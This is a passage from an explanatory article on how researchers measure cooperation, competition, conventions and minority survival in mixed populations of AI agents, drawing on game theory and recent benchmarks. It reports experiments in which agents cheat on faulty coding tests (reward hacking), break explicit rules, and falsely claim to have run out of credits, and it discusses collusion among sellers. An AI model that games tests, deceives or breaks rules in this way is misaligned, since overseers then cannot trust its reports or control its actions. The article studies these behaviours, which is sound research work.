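# Measuring cooperation, competition, norms and the survival of minorities in mixed populations of AI agents

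## What a mixed population of AI agents is and what can be measured in it

A mixed population of AI agents is a group of interacting agents that differ in model, instructions or strategy. In a single-model population, every agent runs on the same model. Mixed populations form when people deploy agents independently, as when a shopper's assistant from one company bargains with a seller's agent from another. A software team may also create one by pairing a strong, expensive model with several cheap ones. Researchers measure how these groups behave together because testing each model alone can give misleading results about the group. Most of their concepts come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

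### Agents and memory

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to adjust what it does next. An agent based on a language model consists of the model and a harness, which is ordinary code that writes the prompts, calls outside tools and keeps the loop running. A much simpler program, such as a few lines of code that copy the opponent's last move, also counts as an agent because it receives observations, remembers one move and chooses actions.

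Language models keep nothing from one call to the next, so an agent remembers only what its harness copies into the prompt. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng et al., 2026), agents play a game in which they come to agree on a meaningless word, and each agent usually remembers the last 20 words it heard. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) gave each inhabitant of a simulated town three memories: an automatic log of events, a diary, and a record of its relations with every other agent. Longer memories slowed agreement in the word game, and an agent that cannot recall the previous round can neither return a favour nor punish a betrayal. Two copies of one model with different memories are therefore different agents for experimental purposes.

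### Payoffs, dilemmas and coordination

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that stands for how good the outcome is for that player. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a benchmark that puts language models through four games of this kind, use these payoffs:

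| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 for you, 2 for the other | 0 for you, 3 for the other |
| **You defect** | 3 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

Cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives the other player 2. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 3 points instead of 2 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both defect for this reason, each gets 1 point, when both could have had 2 by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Games in which each player gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate, are called social dilemmas.

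In a coordination game, the difficulty is instead matching the other player's choice. Suppose two cars approach each other on a narrow road, and each driver gets 1 point if both keep to the right or both keep to the left, and 0 otherwise. Neither driver has a reason to cheat. But the game has two equilibria with the same payoffs, so drivers with identical goals can still crash if they have different habits.

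### Conventions, norms and institutions

Driving on the right is a convention. The left would work equally well, and each driver keeps right because the others do. Queueing is a norm, a shared pattern that people maintain by how they react, for instance by objecting when someone pushes in. A traffic court is an institution, with explicit rules and roles (such as a judge who can impose fines) that change what a driver stands to gain or lose.

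A habit becomes a norm through other agents' reactions to it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) uses an example from research on animals. If every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the same water source, the landscape explains the pattern without a norm. Likewise, no norm is needed to explain why agents all behave alike if each has separately found the best response to its surroundings.

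An institution can change the game that agents play. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma sign an enforceable contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating against a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2, more than the 1 from also defecting, when the two payments cancel. So each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, even if neither is any kinder than before.

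### How payoffs change a population

Payoffs can also determine which agents become common, since users tend to drop assistants that do badly and adopt ones that do well. The replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary game theory, describes a simple version of this process. If *x* is the share of one type of agent in the population, *f* is that type's average payoff and *F* is the average payoff of everyone, then

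dx/dt = x × (f − F)

In words, the growth rate of a type's share equals its payoff minus the population average.

In a population of half cooperators and half defectors, random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once. Cooperators average 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, and defectors average 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. The population average is 1.5, so the cooperators' growth rate is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Over a short step of 0.1 time units, their share changes by 0.5 × (−0.5) × 0.1 = −0.025, from 50% to 47.5%, and the population average falls to 1.475. Defectors earn exactly 1 point more than cooperators at every mix, so the cooperators' share keeps falling until almost everyone defects and earns about 1.

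Repeating the game can reverse this. Suppose each pair plays ten rounds, and the cooperators switch to tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players earn 20 each. Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat loses the first round and then defects, for a total of 9 against the defector's 12. Two defectors earn 10 each. Tit-for-tat therefore earns more on average than defection whenever it makes up more than one ninth of the population. It takes over if it starts above that share and dies out if it starts below.

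The equation assumes random meetings in a very large population. It also cannot add new types, so a type whose share starts at zero stays at zero.

### From tournaments to language models

Tit-for-tat became famous through a computer tournament in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, held in 1980 by Robert Axelrod of the University of Michigan. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) reports that 14 entries played each other in games of 200 rounds and that tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won. It also won a second tournament, and in simulations where successful strategies multiplied, the population almost always ended up cooperating, according to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reproduced the second win from the surviving code and found that the original field was especially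 favourable to tit-for-tat. In 1995 Luc Steels showed, in what became known as the naming game, that simulated agents can build a shared vocabulary by talking in pairs. Later testbeds, such as the sequential social dilemmas of 2017 and Melting Pot in 2021, used reinforcement learning, in which agents learn strategies by trial and error from rewards instead of having them written in advance. Populations of language-model agents began with Generative Agents in 2023, a simulated town of 25 inhabitants, and the social media simulator OASIS has since run as many as a million agents. Most studies of behaviour still run every agent on the same base model, according to *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), so the evidence on mixed populations is much more recent than the methods.

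### Why testing models one at a time is not enough

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that developers test their systems in isolation even though the systems will interact. It distinguishes three ways a group of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for all of them. In collusion, agents cooperate where they should compete, as when sellers keep prices high at the buyers' expense. The report also lists seven conditions that can lead to these failures: private information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable feedback, trouble making credible commitments, goals or abilities that emerge only in the group, and new security weaknesses.

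Their driving experiment illustrates miscoordination. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American practice of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian practice of pulling to the left. The trained models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without this training. Either model could look faultless among drivers with the same habit. The experimenters created the conflict deliberately, so the result shows that such failures can happen, but not how often they would.

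Tewolde and colleagues point out that in social dilemmas, an agent's performance cannot be measured independently of the population around it. In one of their games, three players each chose whether to contribute to a shared pot, with contracts allowed. Qwen3-30B, a small open model, came second of six in an even mix of models. The researchers then applied replicator dynamics for 1,000 steps, so that models with higher payoffs became more common, and Qwen3-30B finished second-worst. A leaderboard based on the even mix would not have been accurate for the later population.

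An agent's own conduct can also change when it works with others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. Among agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams, 4% cheated when the shared record held only honest work, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, with or without that example, so teammates do not affect every model equally. Instructions also had an effect. When one sentence told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. An experimenter who adds teammates and changes the instructions at the same time cannot tell the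 two effects apart.

Vaid used teams of one model at a time, while Akkil and colleagues varied the mix of models in towns of ten agents run for 15 days. Grok 4.1 Fast broke explicit rules in 4.6% of its actions when all its neighbours were also Grok, and in 0.4% when it shared a town with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. These figures come from one representative run of each town, the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and the all-Grok town died out within four days. Grok may have learned restraint from its neighbours in the mixed town, or a collapsing town may provoke more violence whichever models live in it.

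Group size and population size also matter, in different ways. A group is the set of agents that play one game together, and the population is the pool from which groups form. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis and Leibo, 2026), agents imitated whoever earned most, and larger groups ended up mostly selfish, with low payoffs for everyone. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports that a larger population can have the opposite effect. In its game, group members pay into a fund to avert a shared loss. When the whole population was a single group, imitation favoured the model that contributed least. When many groups formed at random from a larger population, imitation favoured the model that contributed exactly its fair share, provided the risk of loss was moderate or high. The two findings are compatible because the smallest contributor in a group always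 keeps more than the other members, but in a larger population, groups of contributors can outearn groups that fail to avert the loss.

### The five things measured

Experiments on mixed populations measure five things, each with its own units.

| Subject | Usual units |
|---|---|
| Cooperation | Percentage of choices that are cooperative; average payoff on a scale from 0 (all defect) to 1 (all cooperate) |
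| Competition | One model's payoff minus its opponents' payoff, per match; in markets, the amount by which prices exceed the competitive price |
| Conventions and norms | Percentage of agents using the same option; number of interactions before they agree; for norms, the fall in conformity when agents can no longer reward or punish each other |
| Institutions | Change in cooperation or payoff when the same population plays with a rule and without it |
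| Minority persistence | The minority's percentage of the population over time; percentage of runs in which it survives |

On the payoff scale for cooperation, a population that averages 1.4 points in the prisoner's dilemma above scores (1.4 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 0.4. A single agent that always defects against cooperators earns 3 points and scores 2, so an individual score above 1 indicates that the agent is taking from others. A high score for the whole population is not always good either, because sellers who collude with one another also score high.

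Different measures can also rank the same population differently. In *Emergence World*, the town run entirely by Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept all ten agents alive and recorded no thefts, assaults or arson. But it also had the most confirmed deceptions of any town, with 18 cases in which an agent claimed to have run out of credits while the ledger showed it still had some.

For all five, the number of agents is a poor guide to the amount of evidence. Agents in one run influence each other, so 24 agents that settle on the same word count as one observation of which word prevails. Minegishi and colleagues therefore ran 108 separate trials for each family of models and counted how often each model's word prevailed.

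## Choosing the population: which agents, in what shares, with which partners

An experiment on a mixed population begins with a choice of agents, and there are usually far more possible groups than a researcher can test. Six models give only six possible groups of five if all the agents in a group must differ, since each group leaves out one model. If models may repeat, the number is 10! / (5! × 5!) = 252. If the seats in the game also differ, for example because one player moves first, the number rises to 6⁵ = 7,776.

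| Design | Groups for six models, five agents each |
|---|---|
| All five agents on the same model | 6 |
| One outsider among four copies of another model | 30 |
| Five different models | 6 |
| Every possible mix, ignoring seats | 252 |

Every group also needs several runs. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) had five agents share a simulated river or orchard. One episode took up to 10,000 model calls, because five agents each acted up to 400 times in each of five trials. At three episodes per group, all 252 groups would need up to 7.6 million calls. The researchers instead ran eight models in single-model teams, plus one mixed team of five models. Nearly every study likewise tests only a sample of the possible groups, and the choice of groups determines which questions it can answer.

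### Control groups, equal shares and lone outsiders

Single-model groups serve as controls. A mixed group may do badly because of the mixing, or because one of its models does badly in any group. Suppose groups made up only of model A score 0.8 and groups made up only of model B score 0.4. If mixing had no effect, a group with four A agents and one B agent would score (4 × 0.8 + 0.4) / 5 = 0.72. Any reliable difference from 0.72 is an effect of mixing.

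Equal shares are a natural choice when nobody knows how common each model will be in practice. The CoopEval benchmark starts with six models in equal numbers. The average then depends heavily on which models the researcher included. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that, without any contract or similar mechanism, the CoopEval mix scored only 0.072 on the payoff scale for cooperation. The older GPT-4o was the only model that sometimes cooperated. Once higher-earning models could spread, it died out and the score fell to 0.021.

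Groups also do not always divide evenly among the models. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), groups of 17 had six agents on Gemini 2.0 Flash, six on Llama 3.3 70B and five on DeepSeek-V3. In groups of 4, 7, 10 and 16, the one extra agent always ran on Gemini. Gemini's share therefore fell from half in groups of four to about a third in groups of 17, which could partly explain any difference between small and large groups. Rotating the extra agent among the models would avoid this.

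A third option is to put one outsider into a group of copies. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) did this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points in teams of its own copies, and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok agent and one to four o4-mini agents scored in between, so the stronger player helped and the mixture itself did no obvious damage. The paper describes this evidence as preliminary. It also didn't test adding a weak player to a strong team, which might lower the score by more than a strong player raises a weak team's.

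### Cross-play, and fixed or changing partners

In cross-play, each model is paired with every other model and with a copy of itself. Six models therefore make 21 pairs, 15 of different models and six of copies. The results form a grid whose diagonal holds the self-play scores, the only scores that many benchmarks report.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) had each model write six programs, in separate attempts, for playing cooperative games. It paired each program with itself, with the same model's other programs, and with other models' programs. This separates two reasons partners may coordinate poorly: they come from different models, or merely from different attempts. Programs by different models were mostly compatible and scored above the best earlier baseline in the tested versions of Overcooked (a kitchen game) and Yokai (a card game). GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1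 made the best pair. Some pairs still scored lower than programs playing with themselves, which a self-play test would have missed.

Partners can also stay together or change from round to round. With a fixed partner, an agent can return favours and punish betrayals, so even a selfish agent may cooperate. Changing partners at random removes most of a selfish agent's reason to cooperate, and it matches the random meetings that the replicator equation assumes. In *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments* (Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues, 2022), people playing a long repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperated 56.1% of the time with fixed partners and 28.5% with shuffled ones.

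*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) found no comparable drop in five small open models. The largest drop was from 93% to 88%, in Google's Gemma 7B, and Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions. But these models are old, and instead of actually changing partners, the researchers told the agent that its opponent would change and then had it play an opponent without memory. The result suggests that small models may ignore a description of who they will meet, but it is weak evidence of how current models behave when partners actually rotate. Researchers can also use a network to limit who meets whom, and this affects whose convention wins.

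### Whether the models are really different

Five models from five companies may amount to fewer than five kinds of agent, because developers train them on much of the same text. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models and a group of people open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some earned a reward for matching a partner's answer, and some earned a reward for giving a different answer from their partner's.

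When rewarded for matching, two copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When rewarded for differing, copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern less strongly, so mixing models reduces similarity but doesn't remove it.

The study also found that pairs of models that gave similar answers when nothing was at stake tended to agree when there was a reward for matching or for differing. As a simple first check, a researcher can ask all the candidate models questions with nothing at stake and see which ones answer alike. If three of five models nearly always act the same way, the population is closer to three types with shares of 60%, 20% and 20% than to five types with 20% each.

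Agents on one model can also differ. Ballestero and colleagues lowered agreement between copies by giving them different personas, and also by raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. Two personas may disagree in a consistent way, while a higher temperature only makes each agent less predictable.

### Melting Pot: separating the rules from the other agents

An agent that does well among familiar partners may have learned to play the game in general or only to play with those partners. Melting Pot, a set of tests that researchers at DeepMind and Google Brain released in 2021, can distinguish the two cases. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) divides each test into a substrate, which is the map, objects and rules, and a background population, which is a set of other agents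 that the researchers train in advance and keep hidden. The agents under test, called the focal population, may practise on the substrate without limit, but they meet the background agents only in the test. If they do worse in the test than in practice, the new partners are the likely cause, because the rules have not changed.

This also makes new tests easy to create, since an old substrate can be reused with a new background population. The first version had more than 80 tests. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 250 tests on over 50 substrates and allowed players to have different roles.

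The shares of the two populations are part of the test. In a resident test, the focal agents are the majority, usually to see whether their way of cooperating survives when a few strangers join. In a visitor test, they are the minority, often to see whether they can pick up the customs of the others. Leibo and colleagues illustrate the need for both tests with a maker of self-driving cars. The company cannot know whether its cars will be rare or will soon make up most of the traffic, so they have to drive safely in either case. A third type of test uses only copies of one agent, to find out what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

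The main score is the focal agents' average payoff. The total payoff of all players would not work for every game, because it is always zero in purely competitive games. But focal agents can raise their own average by taking from the background agents, so Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring the background agents' average payoff and how equally payoffs are distributed among them. In a later contest based on Melting Pot, a score of 0 meant performing as badly as the worst baseline agent and 1 meant matching the best (*Beyond the high score*, 2025), so a score of 1 did not mean full cooperation.

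In an early and unexpected result, agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward often coped worse with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to maximise their own. A plausible reason is that the group-reward agents had trained only with partners that had the same objective.

OpenSocialJax adapts two Melting Pot substrates for language models. In one, apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning a river, and in the other, they grow back only if the agents leave some on the trees. Guo and colleagues also hid some of the rules and changed them between episodes, and the agents could not talk to each other. The mixed team had five agents, one on each of two closed models (GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5) and three open models (Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash).

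In the mixed team at the river, Claude kept cleaning while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one, but Claude earned far less than it had among its own copies. In the orchard, the all-Claude team made the apples last much longer than other teams did. In the mixed team, Claude soon stopped leaving apples to regrow, noting that "Apples held back mostly go to others". The orchard was then bare as quickly as in the other models' teams.

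The results differ between the games because one agent can clean a river for everybody, but it cannot save the apples by holding back while four others eat them. Testing only one of the games would have been misleading, making Claude look like either a reliable cooperator or an ordinary free-rider. The evidence is thin, with three episodes per game and a single mix of agents. Finding out how many restrained agents it takes to save the orchard would require running groups with two, three and four Claude agents.

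### The Concordia contest

Concordia is a platform for text-based simulations in which a language model acts as game master and decides the outcome of each agent's actions. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest held on the platform in late 2024, which applied the Melting Pot method to language agents. The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so the teams competed only on the code around it. This kept rich teams from winning with a better model, but it also means that the contest compared strategies and provides no evidence on how different models interact.

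The organisers built five environments:

| Environment | Situation |
|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma |
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different tastes try to choose the same pub, which may turn out to be closed |
| Haggling | Fruit merchants bargain over prices |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike for higher pay |
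| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders |

Teams could practise on public scenarios. The final test used 14 new ones, which differed in time, place, number of players and background agents. Some were resident tests and some were visitor tests, and a few included uncooperative strangers to check whether an agent could protect itself. Several participants said their agents had done markedly better in practice than in the final test, so they may have fitted their code to the public scenarios.

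The average score was 0.426, where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores possible in each scenario. Agents did fairly poorly in most scenarios, but scored above 0.5 in several and close to 0.9 in one. Only five entries did significantly better than the "rational agent" baseline.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled scenarios with the skills they expected them to require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions, or discouraging antisocial behaviour (enforcing norms against agents who do not cooperate). The best entries differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion, and the lowest-scoring entries were weak at norm enforcement. The finding on persuasion needs some caution because all of the five environments except Haggling carried that label. Scores may have been lower in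 scenarios with persuasion partly because Haggling is easier for other reasons.

### What an Elo rating leaves out

The organisers ranked the entries by Elo, a system from chess that turns pairwise wins and losses into one number per player. The gap between two numbers predicts how often one player will beat the other. The top five entries and the baseline then played each other in a cross-play round, and the order changed considerably:

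| Agent | Elo in the new scenarios | Elo in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |

Some of this may be noise. The first-round leader was only 24 points ahead of the eventual winner, so by the standard formula it would beat that agent about 53% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the leader's fall below the baseline, since it had been 111 points above it. But whether it fell below the baseline depends on the ranking method. Smith and colleagues also ranked the six with three voting rules, which all put in2ai_megamind fourth, above the baseline. All four methods agreed on the top three.

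An agent's rating also depends partly on who else is in the pool, and playing more games does not fix this. Suppose agent A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. In a pool with one of each, every agent wins half its games and all three get the same rating. If two more copies of B join the pool, A wins three of its four games, each B wins about half, and C wins one of four. The ranking is now A, B, C, although no agent has changed. This happens because a single number per agent cannot represent such a cycle.

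A language model's results can depend heavily on its opponents. *SocialGym* (2026) includes Werewolf, in which a few secret werewolves try to avoid being found out by the other players. As the werewolves, GPT-5-mini won 89% of games against other models and 37% against itself, so neither figure measures its general skill in the role. Simple programs show a similar pattern. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across the different settings. It warns that results against a few arbitrarily chosen opponents may not generalise. Publishing the whole cross-play grid, with resident and visitor scores listed separately, is therefore more informative than publishing a ranking.

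### Telling agents who their partners are

Researchers must also decide what to tell agents about each other. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a game in which each could contribute up to 10 points per round to a shared pot. They told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and others, falsely, that they were playing themselves. When both players were told to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o gave about 2.3 points less per round if told its partner was GPT-4o than if told it was another AI agent. When both were told to maximise their own payoff, it gave about 3 points more.

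These effects were fragile. When the researchers reworded the prompt, stopped repeating the rules each round and no longer asked for reasoning in a second study, GPT-4o's differences shrank to about −0.5 and +0.1 points. In the experiments by Ballestero and colleagues, telling models that they faced an identical copy changed their reasoning but had little effect on how often they agreed. Names can matter, but a result from one prompt is weak evidence that they do. Knowing who the others are may also affect how readily an agent conforms.

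In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave each model a score for how similar its partner was, from 0% to 100%, instead of a name. The models then played a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Without a score, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. With one, six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. These were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout, and GPT 5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, and fell to zero at 100%.

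In their written reasoning, the models mostly considered their own payoff. Many treated the score as the probability *p* that the partner would make the same choice, and assumed that the partner would otherwise defect. With the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma table above, cooperating then earns 2*p* on average. Defecting earns 1, because the partner defects either way, so cooperating earns more if *p* is above one half. A few models instead assumed that a partner who did not match them would do the opposite. Defecting then earns *p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p* on average, and cooperating earns more only if *p* is above three quarters.

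An agent's choice may be evidence of what a similar agent will do, but it does not cause the other agent to do it. Decision theorists disagree about whether such evidence is a reason to cooperate, and GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason that it is not.

Even those who accept the argument need a score that helps predict the partner's choices. The researchers therefore repeated the test with five of the models and told them where the score came from. It made little difference whether the source was moral dilemmas, a personality test or a science exam. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that scores based on die rolls or coin tosses were meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. In the earlier test, Gemini, Grok and Qwen had cooperated after being told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Experiments that give agents any information about their partners therefore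 need a control group that receives meaningless information in the same form.

The models also overestimated how similar they were. Their answers often differed on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. When Kundu and colleagues calculated similarity scores from those answers, the models nearly always defected and earned 1.02 points on average, barely more than the 1 point for mutual defection. When the models rated each other's answers and explanations instead, they gave higher scores, cooperated more and earned 1.62. The inflated ratings made them better off here, but an agent that could fake similarity could exploit the same tendency. The scores also had much less effect in a game with more than two players, so results from pairs may not carry over to larger groups.

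## Running a convention experiment: does a population agree, and on what?

A simple first experiment tests whether agents can agree on something arbitrary without a leader. In the naming game, random pairs of agents try to say the same name. The experiment measures whether the whole population ends up using one name, and whether that name is the one the agents prefer when tested alone.

### The game step by step

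Many studies follow the protocol of Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. It has five steps:

1. **Pairing.** A program picks two of the 24 agents at random.
2. **Choice.** Each agent sees ten letters, in an order shuffled for every agent and every interaction, and picks one without seeing the other's choice.
3. **Payoff.** If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
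4. **Memory.** The program records both letters and the payoff in each agent's memory, which holds its last five interactions. The oldest entry then drops out.
5. **Stopping.** The program picks a new pair and continues until nearly all recent interactions are matches, or until a time limit.

The prompt tells the agent to maximise its own points. It doesn't mention a population, and no agent earns points for group-wide agreement.

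If a partner will say a certain letter with probability *p*, choosing that letter earns 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 150*p* − 50 points on average. At the start *p* is about one in ten, so agents lose about 35 points per interaction on average. They can't sit out, so the best choice is always the letter the partner is most likely to say. A perfect reasoner would therefore play the same way if a match earned 1 point and a mismatch earned nothing.

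In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) stopped a run once at least 98% of the last 3*N* interactions were matches, where *N* is the number of agents. With 24 agents, that requires at least 71 matches in the last 72 interactions. If a run didn't reach this threshold, they ended it after 1,000 population rounds of *N* interactions each.

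This rule is stricter for small populations. In a group of 24, a single agent using a different word causes mismatches in about 8% of interactions, so the run continues. In a population of 10,000, 100 such agents cause mismatches in only about 2%, so the run can end while all of them still use a different word. Measuring whether minorities survive therefore requires counting the agents using each word as well as the matches.

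### Do the agents agree?

Ashery and colleagues tested separate populations of Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents. Each population settled on a single letter, three of them by about round 15. Llama 2, the weakest model, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did populations choosing among all 26 letters.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) ran a similar game with twelve small open models. Ten formed a convention in at least 90% of runs, but Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen1.5 7B never did under the standard prompt. All of these models are small or have since been replaced, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current agents.

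### How agents without a preference acquire one

If the ten letters were equivalent, each would win about a tenth of the runs. In Ashery and colleagues' experiments, some letters won much more often than others, and the most frequent winners differed between models.

Individual agents' preferences only sometimes explain which letter a population settles on. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they mostly picked A on their first move, and A always won. But with a pool of ten letters that left out A, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 had no detectable preference on the first move, and their populations still favoured certain letters. This is called collective bias, and it would not show up in tests of single agents with empty memories.

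To find its source, the researchers cut the pool to two letters, Q and M, and recorded how Llama 3.1 70B chose after each possible history. On the first move, the model picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, consistent with a fair coin. On the second move, it kept its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. It still had no overall preference, choosing M 48.7% of the time.

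A preference for M appeared on the third move, when its share rose to 56.3%. The table below pairs histories that are identical except that Q and M are swapped. If the model treated the two letters alike, the two percentages in each row would be equal.

| History of two interactions | Next says M, if X is M | Next says Q, if X is Q |
|---|---|---|
| Said X and heard the other letter, then said the other letter and heard X | 84.8% | 45.1% |
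| Said the other letter and heard X, then matched on X | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Matched on X, then said X and heard the other letter | 15.9% | 6.4% |
| Matched on X twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |

M is ahead in every row, but the first row accounts for almost four fifths of the total difference. The bias therefore comes mainly from agents that have failed twice, saying and hearing each letter once. Their experience gives them no reason to favour either letter, so it is not clear why they lean towards M.

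The lean toward M then grows because, as more agents say M, more pairs match on M, and agents that have matched nearly always keep their letter. Ashery and colleagues call M the strong convention and Q the weak one.

### Larger groups are more predictable

Flint and colleagues extended this work to real words, using eleven pairs such as *her* and *his*. They tested four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. In groups of 24 agents, interaction changed individual preferences in three ways, each of which occurred with both GPT-4o and Llama:

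- **Amplification.** Agents slightly preferred *Mexican* to *American* at first, and the group settled on *Mexican* more often than that preference would suggest.
- **Creation.** Agents had no preference between *White* and *African*, but groups favoured *African*.
- **Reversal.** Agents preferred *straight* to *gay* at first, but groups favoured *gay*.

The direction also depends on the model. Groups running only Phi-4 or only QwQ converged on *her*, and groups running only GPT-4o or only Llama converged on *his*, even though individual agents' initial tendencies between the two words were almost the same across models. When Minegishi and colleagues mixed models in a group, the stronger model's convention took over.

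The number of agents also matters. Llama's reversal from *straight* to *gay* appeared only in groups of six or more, so an experiment with four agents would have favoured *straight*. More generally, the favoured word won a larger share of runs as the population grew, and above a certain size it won every run that reached agreement. This threshold ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between *short* and *tall*, to about 10,000, for QwQ choosing between *Black* and *White*. Anagnou and Salge conclude that population size can even affect whether such a convention counts as a norm.

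Large Llama populations, however, often failed to agree on whether to use *old* or *young*, or *less* or *more*, and a few small QwQ populations never settled on *husband* or *wife*.

### Simulating thousands of agents

Running 10,000 agents for 1,000 rounds would take 20 million model calls, because each round has 10,000 interactions with two choices each. Flint and colleagues avoided this by measuring each model's behaviour once and then simulating it.

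With two words to choose from, an interaction can leave four different records in an agent's memory, because the agent may have said either word and heard either word. An agent that remembers up to five interactions can therefore be in 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 states, including the empty one. The researchers wrote a prompt for each state, took the language model's scores for the two permitted words at the point where the answer would appear, and converted them into a table of probabilities. A simulated agent looks up its current memory in this table and draws a word at random with those probabilities.

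To check the table, the researchers compared it with text that Phi-4 generated, using a shorter memory of three interactions. The probabilities differed significantly in 4 of 64 states, and chance alone would produce about 3. In the three cases where the researchers ran both simulated and real populations, the two favoured the same words to a similar degree.

The method has two limits. With ten names instead of two, each interaction has 100 possible records and the table would need more than 10 billion states, so the results for very large populations come from games with two names. The model must also answer without reasoning first, because each chain of reasoning would act as a different prompt. The simulations may therefore be a poor guide to agents that reason before choosing, as many current ones do.

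For very large populations, even the simulation is unnecessary. A mean-field equation follows the share of agents in each memory state instead of following individuals:

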